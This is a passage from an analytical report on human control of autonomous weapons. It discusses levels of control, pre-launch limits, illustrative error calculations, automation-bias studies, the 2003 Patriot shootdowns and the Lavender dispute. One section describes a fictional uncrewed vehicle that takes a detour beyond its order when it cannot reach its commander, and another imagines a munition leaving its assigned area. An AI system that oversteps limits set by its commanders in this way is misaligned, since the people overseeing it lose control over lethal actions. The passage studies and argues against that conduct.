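The roboticist Noel Sharkey shortened this to five levels for weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted his levels, with small changes to the last two, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The table uses their version.

| Level | Who does what | Position of the person | In the tractor case |
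|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop | The operator finds an armoured vehicle on the video feed and directs a munition at it |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them | In the loop | The software marks six vehicles and the operator picks two |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | In the loop | The munition circles until the operator approves the strike |
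| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | On the loop | The munition strikes unless the operator cancels |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of goals set beforehand | Out of the loop | The operator has no influence after launch |

Both five-level scales leave out what the machine reports after it acts, which separates levels 7 to 10 on the older scale. A report can't help the driver of the first tractor, but it could save the driver of the second, because an operator who hears about a mistaken strike can call off the other munitions.

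### A strict default with exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should stop malfunctions from causing unlawful harm, keep someone legally accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They doubt that any single level of control can do this for every weapon. They consider the Dutch government's approach, which located control mainly in the planning of an attack, too permissive because conditions can change while a weapon loiters. But a rule that a person must pick every target would outlaw systems that few people object to, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts incoming rockets.

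They therefore propose a treaty with a strict default of level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an "if-then" rule for a specific type of weapon and use. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and the machine. It would state whether the task is defensive, whether planners already know the targets, whether the targets are likely to contain people, and whether civilians or friendly forces are nearby. It would also cover features that make a machine harder to predict, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making. The "then" part would give the required level of control.

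Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a few exceptions of this kind:

- Level 3 could suffice for targets that planners selected in advance, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed.
- Level 3 could also suffice against combatants or occupied vehicles in places like deserts and the high seas, provided that no civilians are there. A person would still check whether anyone was surrendering or wounded.
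- Level 4 could suffice for purely defensive systems that protect occupied sites or vehicles from shells and rockets. Their examples are Iron Dome, the American Phalanx and the German MANTIS.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that every targeting decision is traceable to a person. Their example of a permissible weapon is a salvo of missiles fired at a column of tanks that an operator has already identified. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1 because a person chose the column. They call the British Brimstone missile a borderline case when it searches a "kill box", an area that the operator has marked out, and they would not make an exception for it. The operator has reason to believe that the box contains valid targets but has not identified them.

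Under this scheme, the battalion commander was wrong to choose level 4. The munitions were loitering in search of unidentified targets, the mission was offensive, and civilians were in the area. All of this points to level 1 or 2, so the operator should have chosen each vehicle.

An officer could apply such rules far more easily than an instruction to keep control "meaningful". But the exceptions depend on international agreement, which is years away at best after the November conference. A treaty that contained the default before states had agreed on the exceptions would forbid the normal use of Iron Dome. A defence ministry could adopt such rules for its own forces without waiting for a treaty, though it would need to define "defensive" narrowly. The crew of the *Vincennes* were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner, so the exception is much safer for shells and rockets than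 for anything that might be carrying passengers.

### Turning the five factors into a procedure

The 2014 guidance by Kuptel and Williams takes a looser approach. They call the division of control between human and machine the most important trade-off in using these systems, and list five factors to consider: the type of decision given to the machine, the command relationship between human and machine, the operating environment, the risk if the machine decides wrongly, and the military benefit. They do not rank or weight the factors, or explain how to use them to choose a level of control.

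One way to make the list usable is to start at level 1 and require the planner to justify each step down:

1. List the functions that the machine will perform alone, and assess each one separately.
2. Describe the environment using current information. This covers civilian traffic, how quickly it could change, whether the enemy can jam the link, and whether testers tried the system in similar conditions.
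3. Estimate the harm from wrong decisions, including how many the machine is likely to make and whether anyone could stop them in time.
4. Identify what the next level down would gain. If approval takes 20 seconds and the targets are parked, there is little to gain by skipping it.
5. Settle the command relationship, meaning who authorises the level, who supervises, who may change the level, and what the machine does if it cannot reach them.

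The planner moves down a level only if the benefit is unavailable at the higher level and the expected harm is still lawful and acceptable. Kuptel and Williams list the command relationship second, but it comes last here because the planner cannot sensibly assign an operator before knowing what that person will have to watch.

In the tractor case, the second step would have prompted someone to ask the patrol about farm traffic. The fourth would have shown that the argument for level 4 was weak. Striking moving vehicles before they reach cover is a real military benefit, but letting one operator handle ten munitions mostly saves staff, and the battalion could have assigned more operators. Kuptel and Williams say the ultimate test is whether commanders and operators were "reasonably justified" in using the system in that environment. Written answers to these five points would be good evidence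 of whether they were.

Nayak and colleagues prefer a numerical score. They give 30 per cent of the weight to the ability to override the system, 25 per cent each to understanding it and predicting its actions, and 10 per cent each to the time available to intervene and the ability to audit decisions. They describe the weights as illustrative and found no published study that had elicited weights for these dimensions. Such a score can hide a fatal weakness. If each dimension runs from 0 to 1 and a planner adds the weighted results, a system that scores 0 for time and 1 for everything else gets 0.9, even though nobody could use the override before the strike. A planner is better off treating an unacceptable result on any one factor as decisive.

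### Limits set before launch

At level 4 or 5, people exercise most of their control through the settings they fix before release. The main settings are target type, area, duration, number of attacks and behaviour when communications fail.

Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to recognise targets. It might reliably distinguish tanks from cars but confuse them with bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Users could require a match from every sensor, raise the confidence needed for an attack, or load a list of markings that rule out an attack. But stricter settings also make the weapon miss real targets. For example, a tank on soft ground may produce hardly any vibration, so a weapon that needs a vibration reading might never attack it.

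Limits on area and duration can compensate for such weaknesses, as Roorda argued. Wood would keep this weapon away from farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but tanks may be. Physical limits are the most dependable. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, whatever its software does. A short mission also helps because the commander's information about the area has less time to go out of date.

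The number of attacks limits the damage. Ten munitions with one warhead each can make at most ten mistaken strikes. Releasing them two at a time would let the operator check the results of the first two before releasing more.

The hardest setting to choose is how a munition responds when it loses communications. It could land, circle without attacking, destroy itself in a safe place or carry on with its mission. If it stops attacking, the enemy can prevent an attack by jamming the link, but if it carries on, jamming removes the supervision that may have justified its release. A manufacturer's default cannot suit both farmland and the open sea, so the commander has to choose the response for each mission.

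### How traffic changes the number of mistakes

A simple calculation shows why these settings need local information. Suppose the area contains 20 military vehicles and 40 civilian ones. The software detects 90 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles for military ones. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon. The expected share of civilian vehicles among the nominated targets is:

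**civilian share = (C × f) ÷ (M × d + C × f)**

Here C is the number of civilian vehicles, f the false-alarm rate, M the number of military vehicles and d the detection rate. The software nominates 18 military vehicles and, on average, 0.8 civilian ones, so about 4 per cent of its targets are civilian. With 400 civilian vehicles and the same accuracy, it nominates 18 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones, and the civilian share rises to about 31 per cent.

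| Civilian vehicles | Setting | Civilian share of targets | Expected wrong hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ten attacks | 4% | 0.4 |
| 400 | Ten attacks | 31% | 3.1 |
| 400 | Three attacks | 31% | 0.9 |
| 400 | Ten attacks, stricter threshold (70% detection, 0.5% false alarms) | 12.5% | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that the software assesses each vehicle once, that its test error rates hold in this area, that the munitions choose at random among the nominated targets and always hit, and that nobody filters the nominations. Averages can also be falsely reassuring. Even with 40 civilian vehicles, the chance that at least one of ten attacks hits a civilian vehicle is about 35 per cent if the attacks are independent.

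A munition that circles for 30 minutes is unlikely to look at each vehicle only once, as the calculation assumes. If it examined every vehicle five times, with an independent 2 per cent chance of error each time, it would nominate nearly 10 per cent of the civilian vehicles at least once. With 40 civilian vehicles in the area, about 16 per cent of its targets would be civilian instead of 4 per cent. Real errors are not independent, because a tractor that resembles a troop carrier once will probably do so again, so the true figure may well lie between 4 and 16 per cent. A commander who reads "2 per cent" in a test report therefore needs to know whether the rate is per vehicle, per look or per hour.

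None of these percentages is a legal limit. But a commander who knows that 31 per cent of the targets will probably be civilian would struggle to claim that the resulting deaths were unforeseen. If an operator could reject most of the wrong nominations with little military disadvantage, the duty to take feasible precautions is a strong argument for level 3 or higher. The number of errors the operator would catch depends on how well people supervise such systems.

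### Whether limits set in advance can suffice

Wood argues that a person can have meaningful control over a weapon even if they cannot influence it after launch. If a user wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square, understands the weapon and sets suitable limits, the user has made the decision and each strike carries it out. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". If it hits a bulldozer by mistake, the user is in the same position as a soldier who throws a grenade into a building knowing that civilians might be inside. Wood assumes that users are competent and act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

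A "will-offloading" system lets people hand over their judgment. Wood's main example is decision-support software, whose users may come to defer to its recommendations even though they formally make every decision. An operator at level 2 or 3 could then have less real control than a commander who planned a level 5 mission carefully. This is a serious challenge to Amoroso and Tamburrini's ranking, but it compares a careful commander with a careless operator. Commanders can be careless too, for instance by copying the settings from the last mission.

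Wood's idea of control is also very broad. To Wood, a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with gross negligence. This keeps the shooter responsible, but it means that a weapon can be under meaningful control when nobody should be using it. With 400 civilian vehicles in the area, the ten munitions could extend the commander's will and still be expected to destroy three civilian vehicles. Wood's argument supports the claim that commanders remain responsible, but it offers much less support for the claim that limits set in advance protect civilians.

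*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes making the planning more rigorous with a document called an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would likewise decide in advance for periods when they cannot follow events because the machines act too fast, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or in too large a number. They would first simulate scenarios with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down a cyber defence or speeding up a long undersea patrol until people could follow it.

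The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can handle, the missions it covers and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It would also contain rules for safety, damaged machines and record-keeping. For the ten munitions, it would have required someone to record how they perform near farm machinery, and even "not tested" would have been useful.

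Devitt explains why a directive should not rely on a sensor's confidence alone. A machine may report 95 per cent confidence that it has detected an enemy truck when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it, or when fog makes every vehicle look like a truck. The directive therefore needs conditions that do not depend on the same sensor, such as a ban on attacks in fog or a requirement for a second source.

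The medical comparison is imperfect because the farmers, unlike patients, have not accepted the risks to themselves, and because nobody is there to interpret the munition's instructions as a doctor interprets a patient's wishes at the bedside. Devitt also mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. Soldiers can abandon a failing plan, but a munition can do so only in ways that somebody has programmed.

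Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use the same phrase as Devitt but would give machines more latitude. They start from mission command, a method with Prussian roots that NATO has adopted as its overall philosophy of command. Commanders state the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and leave subordinates to work out how to do the job. Hepworth and colleagues argue that constantly supervising machines gives up the advantage of speed and depends on a communications link that an enemy can attack.

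Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of an uncrewed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses a partly concealed route and orders the vehicle to report, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle cannot reach the commander at first, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when the message arrives partway through. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as a success because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when the original instruction no longer fitted the situation.

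For an ambulance that seems right, since waiting could kill the patient. But the same logic might let a munition follow an armoured vehicle out of its assigned 4 square kilometres after losing contact, because the commander wanted the armour destroyed. Orders to machines should therefore separate preferences from fixed limits. A machine can trade off speed, fuel and concealment, but it should not be able to relax the limits on target type, area, duration or number of attacks, even if that would serve the mission.

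The evidence for applying mission command to machines is also thin. In 2020 the analyst Robert Bunker judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative applied to machines only in part. Hepworth and colleagues change all four judgments to "yes", with qualifications for two, relying largely on a story they wrote themselves. They accept that mutual trust does not apply to machines. Machines also lack a subordinate's ability to refuse orders, and Kuptel and Williams considered built-in constraints all the more necessary because a machine cannot disobey an illegal order.

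*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. If that argument is right, carefully chosen limits would not answer every objection to these weapons, even if the limits worked perfectly.

### What a level leaves out

Scales can mislead because a level shows who acts last, but little about what that person knows or how much damage the machine can do. A level 5 weapon released for 30 seconds against a warship in empty waters may leave people more control than a level 3 system whose operator has to approve a new target every five seconds. The level also depends on how one describes the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini place a salvo against a known column of tanks at level 1, but someone who looked at each missile separately could place the same salvo at level 5.

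Kuptel and Williams (2014) noted that there was no consensus on how to classify levels of autonomy, but they still wanted an agreed standard for expressing human control. Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024) that machine autonomy is bounded, much as human rationality is. On that view, "fully autonomous" poorly describes a munition confined to 4 square kilometres for 30 minutes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which concerns civilian software, grades AI agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats the level as a design decision separate from the system's capability and surroundings, so a highly capable machine can still run under close control. But a commander has to consider the surroundings when choosing the level, since the same munition is expected to make 0.4 mistakes in light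 traffic and 3.1 in heavy traffic.

Levels are still a convenient shorthand if orders also state the settings. An order for the tractor mission might require level 3 for strikes and allow only tracked armour as targets. It might also set limits of 4 square kilometres, 30 minutes and ten attacks, and forbid strikes if the link fails, and an investigator could check every term of the order.

### When the situation changes after launch

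A commander can choose a level of control that is right at launch but wrong ten minutes later. The proportion of mistakes rises if civilian traffic increases or military vehicles leave. If 15 of the 20 military vehicles drive away and the 40 civilian vehicles stay, the civilian share of nominated targets rises from about 4 to about 15 per cent. Kuptel and Williams add that algorithms tuned closely to well-tested conditions may cope less well with unexpected ones.

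Planners can use the same formula to set a condition for stopping. With 20 military vehicles present, the civilian share reaches 10 per cent when there are 100 civilian vehicles. If the commander considers a higher share unacceptable, a second drone could count the traffic, and the operator could suspend attacks once the count reached the threshold. Counting vehicles is easier than identifying them, but a count would not show whether the armour had left. The operator would also have to watch for that, or the commander could make the mission short enough that the armour was unlikely to leave.

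Some changes happen too late for anyone to react. Wood points out that users of anti-tank mines and long-range artillery also cannot control everything that happens before impact. This is a fair defence of a weapon that strikes within a minute of release, but it is weaker for one that loiters for half an hour, because the commander chose to leave that much time for circumstances to change and could have allowed less.

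### When control can also be scaled down

If a commander can raise the level of human control over a system, a later commander can usually lower it. The Brimstone missile is an example. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an earlier version that worked only autonomously was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser. The resulting dual-mode missile let the crew use either the laser or the autonomous mode. A crew could return to the autonomous mode in a war with looser rules, or if enemy defences made it dangerous to keep a laser on the target.

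Lowering the level of human control is sometimes right, as when a ship faces a mass of incoming missiles. But a temporary exception can become the normal setting if operators are scarce or approvals are slow. Kuptel and Williams advised requiring higher authority for certain tasks and considering constraints that prevent illegal use. A sensible rule based on this advice would let any operator raise the level at once, but only a more senior commander could lower it, for a stated reason and a single mission, after which the system would automatically return to the stricter setting. For missile defence, the senior commander could give permission in advance so that the rule did not delay the ship's response.

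Close control requires people and data links, which software locks cannot supply. A battalion with ten munitions in the air and one operator may own a system that offers level 3 but have no practical way to control it more closely than level 4 allows. Planners should count a level as available only if the unit has enough staff and a reliable enough link to use it.

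## Checking that people can exercise the control assigned to them

A battalion with a trained operator and a working data link can still have nobody able to save the tractor driver. Boardman and McNeish call this "nominal human control" in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, and diplomats in the UN expert group have begun to use the term. People are included in the system mainly to satisfy policy, but they have too little time, understanding or influence to affect what it does.

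Boardman and McNeish, who work at a British defence laboratory, list six dimensions of control that a NATO research team developed. They include freedom of choice, time to act, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, require an informed, conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in trained hands. For someone supervising attacks, all this comes down to five needs:

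- time to examine each nomination and send a command before the munition strikes
- information that does not come only from the software that made the nomination
- an understanding of what the software confuses, and in what conditions
- authority to refuse without first proving that the machine is wrong
- a means of stopping the attack that works over the link the unit actually has

Missing information is the hardest of these to notice. If the screen shows only the vehicles that the software nominated, the operator can reject a tractor but, however carefully they check, can't see the safer target that the software ranked too low to display. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software ranked highest.

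People can also be reluctant to use the authority they have been given. The Modern War Institute points out that commanders who follow their own judgment and get it wrong may look negligent, whereas those who follow the AI can say that they used the most advanced tool available. An operator who cancels a strike on a real troop carrier faces the same problem, although operators may also be blamed for allowing a bad strike. The commander could reduce the pressure not to cancel by ordering that nobody has to justify a cancellation during the mission.

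### Ten nominations in one minute

Suppose all ten munitions nominate a target within the same minute, and the operator needs eight seconds to examine each nomination. Examining all ten takes 80 seconds, so when the minute ends, the operator has fully reviewed only seven.

The outcome for those three depends on what the system does when the operator doesn't respond. At level 4 it attacks, so all three attacks go ahead. At level 3 it holds, so the three munitions keep circling and some real targets may reach cover. The operator's skill and effort are the same in both cases.

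The table applies this to the heavy traffic described earlier, in which about 31 per cent of nominations are civilian vehicles. It assumes that a reviewer recognises 80 per cent of the civilian vehicles and never rejects a military one, that two reviewers make independent mistakes, and that either reviewer can reject a target alone.

| Arrangement | Nominations without a full review | Expected wrong hits if silence means attack | Expected wrong hits if silence means hold |
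|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Two operators, five nominations each | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two operators, both checking every nomination | 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the system attacks when no operator responds, the second operator should take half the nominations. If it holds fire instead, having both operators check each nomination is safer, though the battalion then attacks fewer real targets in that minute.

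The timing of nominations also matters more than their average rate. If all ten nominations arrive at once and each munition strikes after 20 seconds unless someone cancels, one operator can complete only two reviews, and the other eight attacks go ahead without review. An order should therefore limit how many nominations can await review at the same time, which releasing the munitions in pairs would do.

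Decision-support systems create the same problem on a larger scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a system called Maven to match, with only 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates the difference with a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is about 180 times as many, so each target gets far less scrutiny unless the number of reviewers also grows. Demand for targets also tends to rise during a war. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks, forces get through their prepared target list and start asking how fast staff can generate more.

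### Experiments on trust in machine advice

The assumption that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of civilian vehicles is only a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. Researchers have studied two opposite ways a reviewer can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can lead people to act on bad advice or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

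*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study in this field, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as wing shape. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The study randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

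People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the overconfidence that comes with a little knowledge. But participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. They therefore had good reason to take advice, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The study is better evidence of how much each group relies on AI than of whether that reliance is excessive.

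Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Counting only trials in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs about equally often for both.

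Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure probably overstates their distrust. Kahn and colleagues count 516 trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if every easier round with AI advice were included (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of the nine conditions). The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answers in those rounds did not reject the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

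They also acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the cadets more careful. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, all of them were at an American academy, and they were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice against the public's 52 per cent.

*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The experiments found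 no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

In a simulation, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy also deferred little to machines. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed each trainee 12 filmed encounters and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels that imitated AI object recognition, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference. In one series, trainees made more mistakes when the person held a camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels could have helped there, but apparently they did not.

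Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. The study could also easily have missed a moderate effect because its sample was small.

Researchers can give hundreds of students the same task, which helps isolate one cause at a time, but students have not spent years in a service that rewards speed. Serving personnel have that experience, and the Israeli study added a realistic interface, but its participants did not face the consequences of a real strike. Simulations record what people do, which surveys of attitudes cannot. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, for example, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at two American war colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. Their trust depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight conditions, but the survey could not show whether they would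 check the AI's output when tired.

Automation bias is more likely in real supervision than in these experiments, for two reasons. In the studies by Horowitz, Kahn and their colleagues, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator at level 3 or 4 usually sees the machine's nomination first. Real operators may also have seen the machine be right hundreds of times. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

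### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Units defaulted to the automated settings, an organisational practice that made the outcome more likely.

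The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss reported in 2004 that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working properly, and the battery lacked its normal communications with headquarters, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

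A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar conclusion in 2005. The Patriot was largely automatic, and the army trained operators to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks the army had prepared for, but in Iraq there were only nine engagements with enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a low error rate was dangerous. The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

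The crew had the means to hold fire, and a minute would have been enough time to do so. But they lacked independent information and a sound understanding of when the system made mistakes. Their decision is also hard to call a personal failing, because they did what the army had trained them to do.

The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Teaching operators simply to distrust machines would therefore be a poor response to the Patriot cases.

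### The dispute over Lavender

Israeli forces have used a system called Lavender in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. It gives Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 people as potential targets in the first weeks of the war. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though the army knew about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong.

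The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a reply quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, it called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said that its systems help human analysts and do not replace them, that the *+972* figures were "baseless in fact", and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

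Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. But the NZ Herald reports that several officers had long worried that faster machine analysis hid underlying flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not show how staff had derived the intelligence.

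Public records do not establish how long officers spent on each target. Even a reliable figure of 20 seconds could describe either a final signature after hours of analysis or the only time a person looked at the case. The number of targets does not prove that reviews were rushed either, because a hundred analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 people in about 62 working hours apiece. If reviews did take 20 seconds, someone had probably decided that was enough time.

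This might also reconcile the *+972* account with the Israeli experiment, in which personnel were wary of machine advice. Officers can be sceptical of a system and still approve its targets quickly if their commanders have told them to accept its error rate. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not automation bias. At a 10 per cent error rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake, and training the officers who approved them would not have corrected the policy.

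### Training, delay and second opinions

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) recommends qualifying exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification for units, and a responsible AI officer in each unit. The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect, because the West Point study did not compare trained and untrained cadets. Its most useful result is that cadets responded to how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, which suggests teaching operators about the record of the particular system they use. A short general introduction to AI might do harm if Horowitz and Kahn are right that a little knowledge increases reliance.

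Forced delay is another common proposal. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) collects recommendations from 47 experts, including soldiers, lawyers and engineers. They suggested limiting speed except against fast incoming threats, and giving users practice with the off switch and ways to challenge an output using other sources. One called for "tactical patience". These are informed opinions that nobody in the project tested. The Tornado case supports delay more directly, because a few more seconds would probably have changed the classification.

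Delay helps most when new information is likely to arrive, but it can also reduce control. If a rule makes the operator spend at least 20 seconds on each nomination, he or she can review only three in a minute, and at level 4 the other seven munitions attack without review. The rule therefore has to delay the attacks as well as the operator's decisions.

A second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent of civilian vehicles would raise the combined rate to 96 per cent, but only if the two make independent mistakes. Two people looking at the same blurred image will often make the same mistake. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes how this can happen without any AI. Ramos was leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Because the three sources agreed, Ramos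 authorised fire, but the decision was wrong and two Rangers were wounded. A useful second reviewer therefore needs a different source, such as another drone's camera or the patrol that has just left the area.

There is some experimental evidence that interface design helps. In the Israeli study, explanations reduced the aversion to the system and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. But making people more willing to approve strikes is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged users to verify the output, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. The munitions' interface could show the operator the image first and reveal the software's label only after the operator has classified the vehicle. This would reproduce the safeguard built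 into the American experiments, but would add a few seconds per target.

The duty to verify targets gives commanders a legal reason to adopt such measures. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* observes that legal discussion of these systems has focused on operators, particularly their time, knowledge and biases. Operators rarely control how many targets they receive or how quickly, but commanders do, so the duty should cover staffing and pace as well as the operators' own checks.

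### Ninety seconds to decide

A 2026 article in The Cove imagines an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation at 2.47 in the morning. A coalition partner supplied the software, which reports a confidence of 0.94, and the commander has never met the people who studied the target. There are 90 seconds in which to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander has to ask on the spot whether they are operating to the partner's standard or Australia's. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet say what standard applies in this situation, and proposes five procedures for units to adapt:

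- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the name of the model and the origin of the data, and the commander acknowledges each before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag recommendations that rest on doubtful data or a recently updated model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what they must document and can trigger a later review.
- A second authority must agree to the strike above a set threshold, for example of expected civilian harm.
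- The legal officer asks five prepared questions, such as whether the unit can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI.
- The unit reviews AI-derived strikes afterwards.

The legal officer's first question is the most valuable, because it forces someone to look for evidence that the software did not produce. But asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves only six seconds for each question and its answer, so the procedure can work only if the unit gathered the evidence earlier. That was possible in this scenario, because the partner's analysts had spent 16 hours on the target and could have briefed the Australians before the 30 seconds began. The two countries could also have agreed before the shift on whose standard applied.

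The flag for doubtful data seems too weak. Extra documentation will not save a person who is about to die because a model received a bad update the day before. A flagged recommendation should at least need the second authority's approval, and it should be held if that authority does not respond.

The Cove encourages units to try one of these procedures before their next exercise. A unit could measure the results by mixing known civilian vehicles into the nominations, much as airport security software inserts fake images of weapons to test screeners. The battalion in the tractor case could do this with recorded footage. If an operator caught all 20 planted tractors, the true miss rate could still be about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it was below 5 per cent would take 59 tractors without a miss. The test should also run at ten nominations a minute with the usual delay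 on the link, because an operator who catches every tractor at a relaxed pace may miss several at that speed.

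## Keeping records and investigating a harmful attack

A battalion can test how often its operators miss tractors by planting some. But when an attack kills a real driver, investigators need to know what happened in that attack, and they can find out only if the munitions and the people involved left records. Kuptel and Williams asked states to consider building "auditing, verification and data retention" into autonomous systems, but their guidance does not list what a system should record. They also worried that people could use such systems for illegal acts with too little involvement to be identified.

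### What to record

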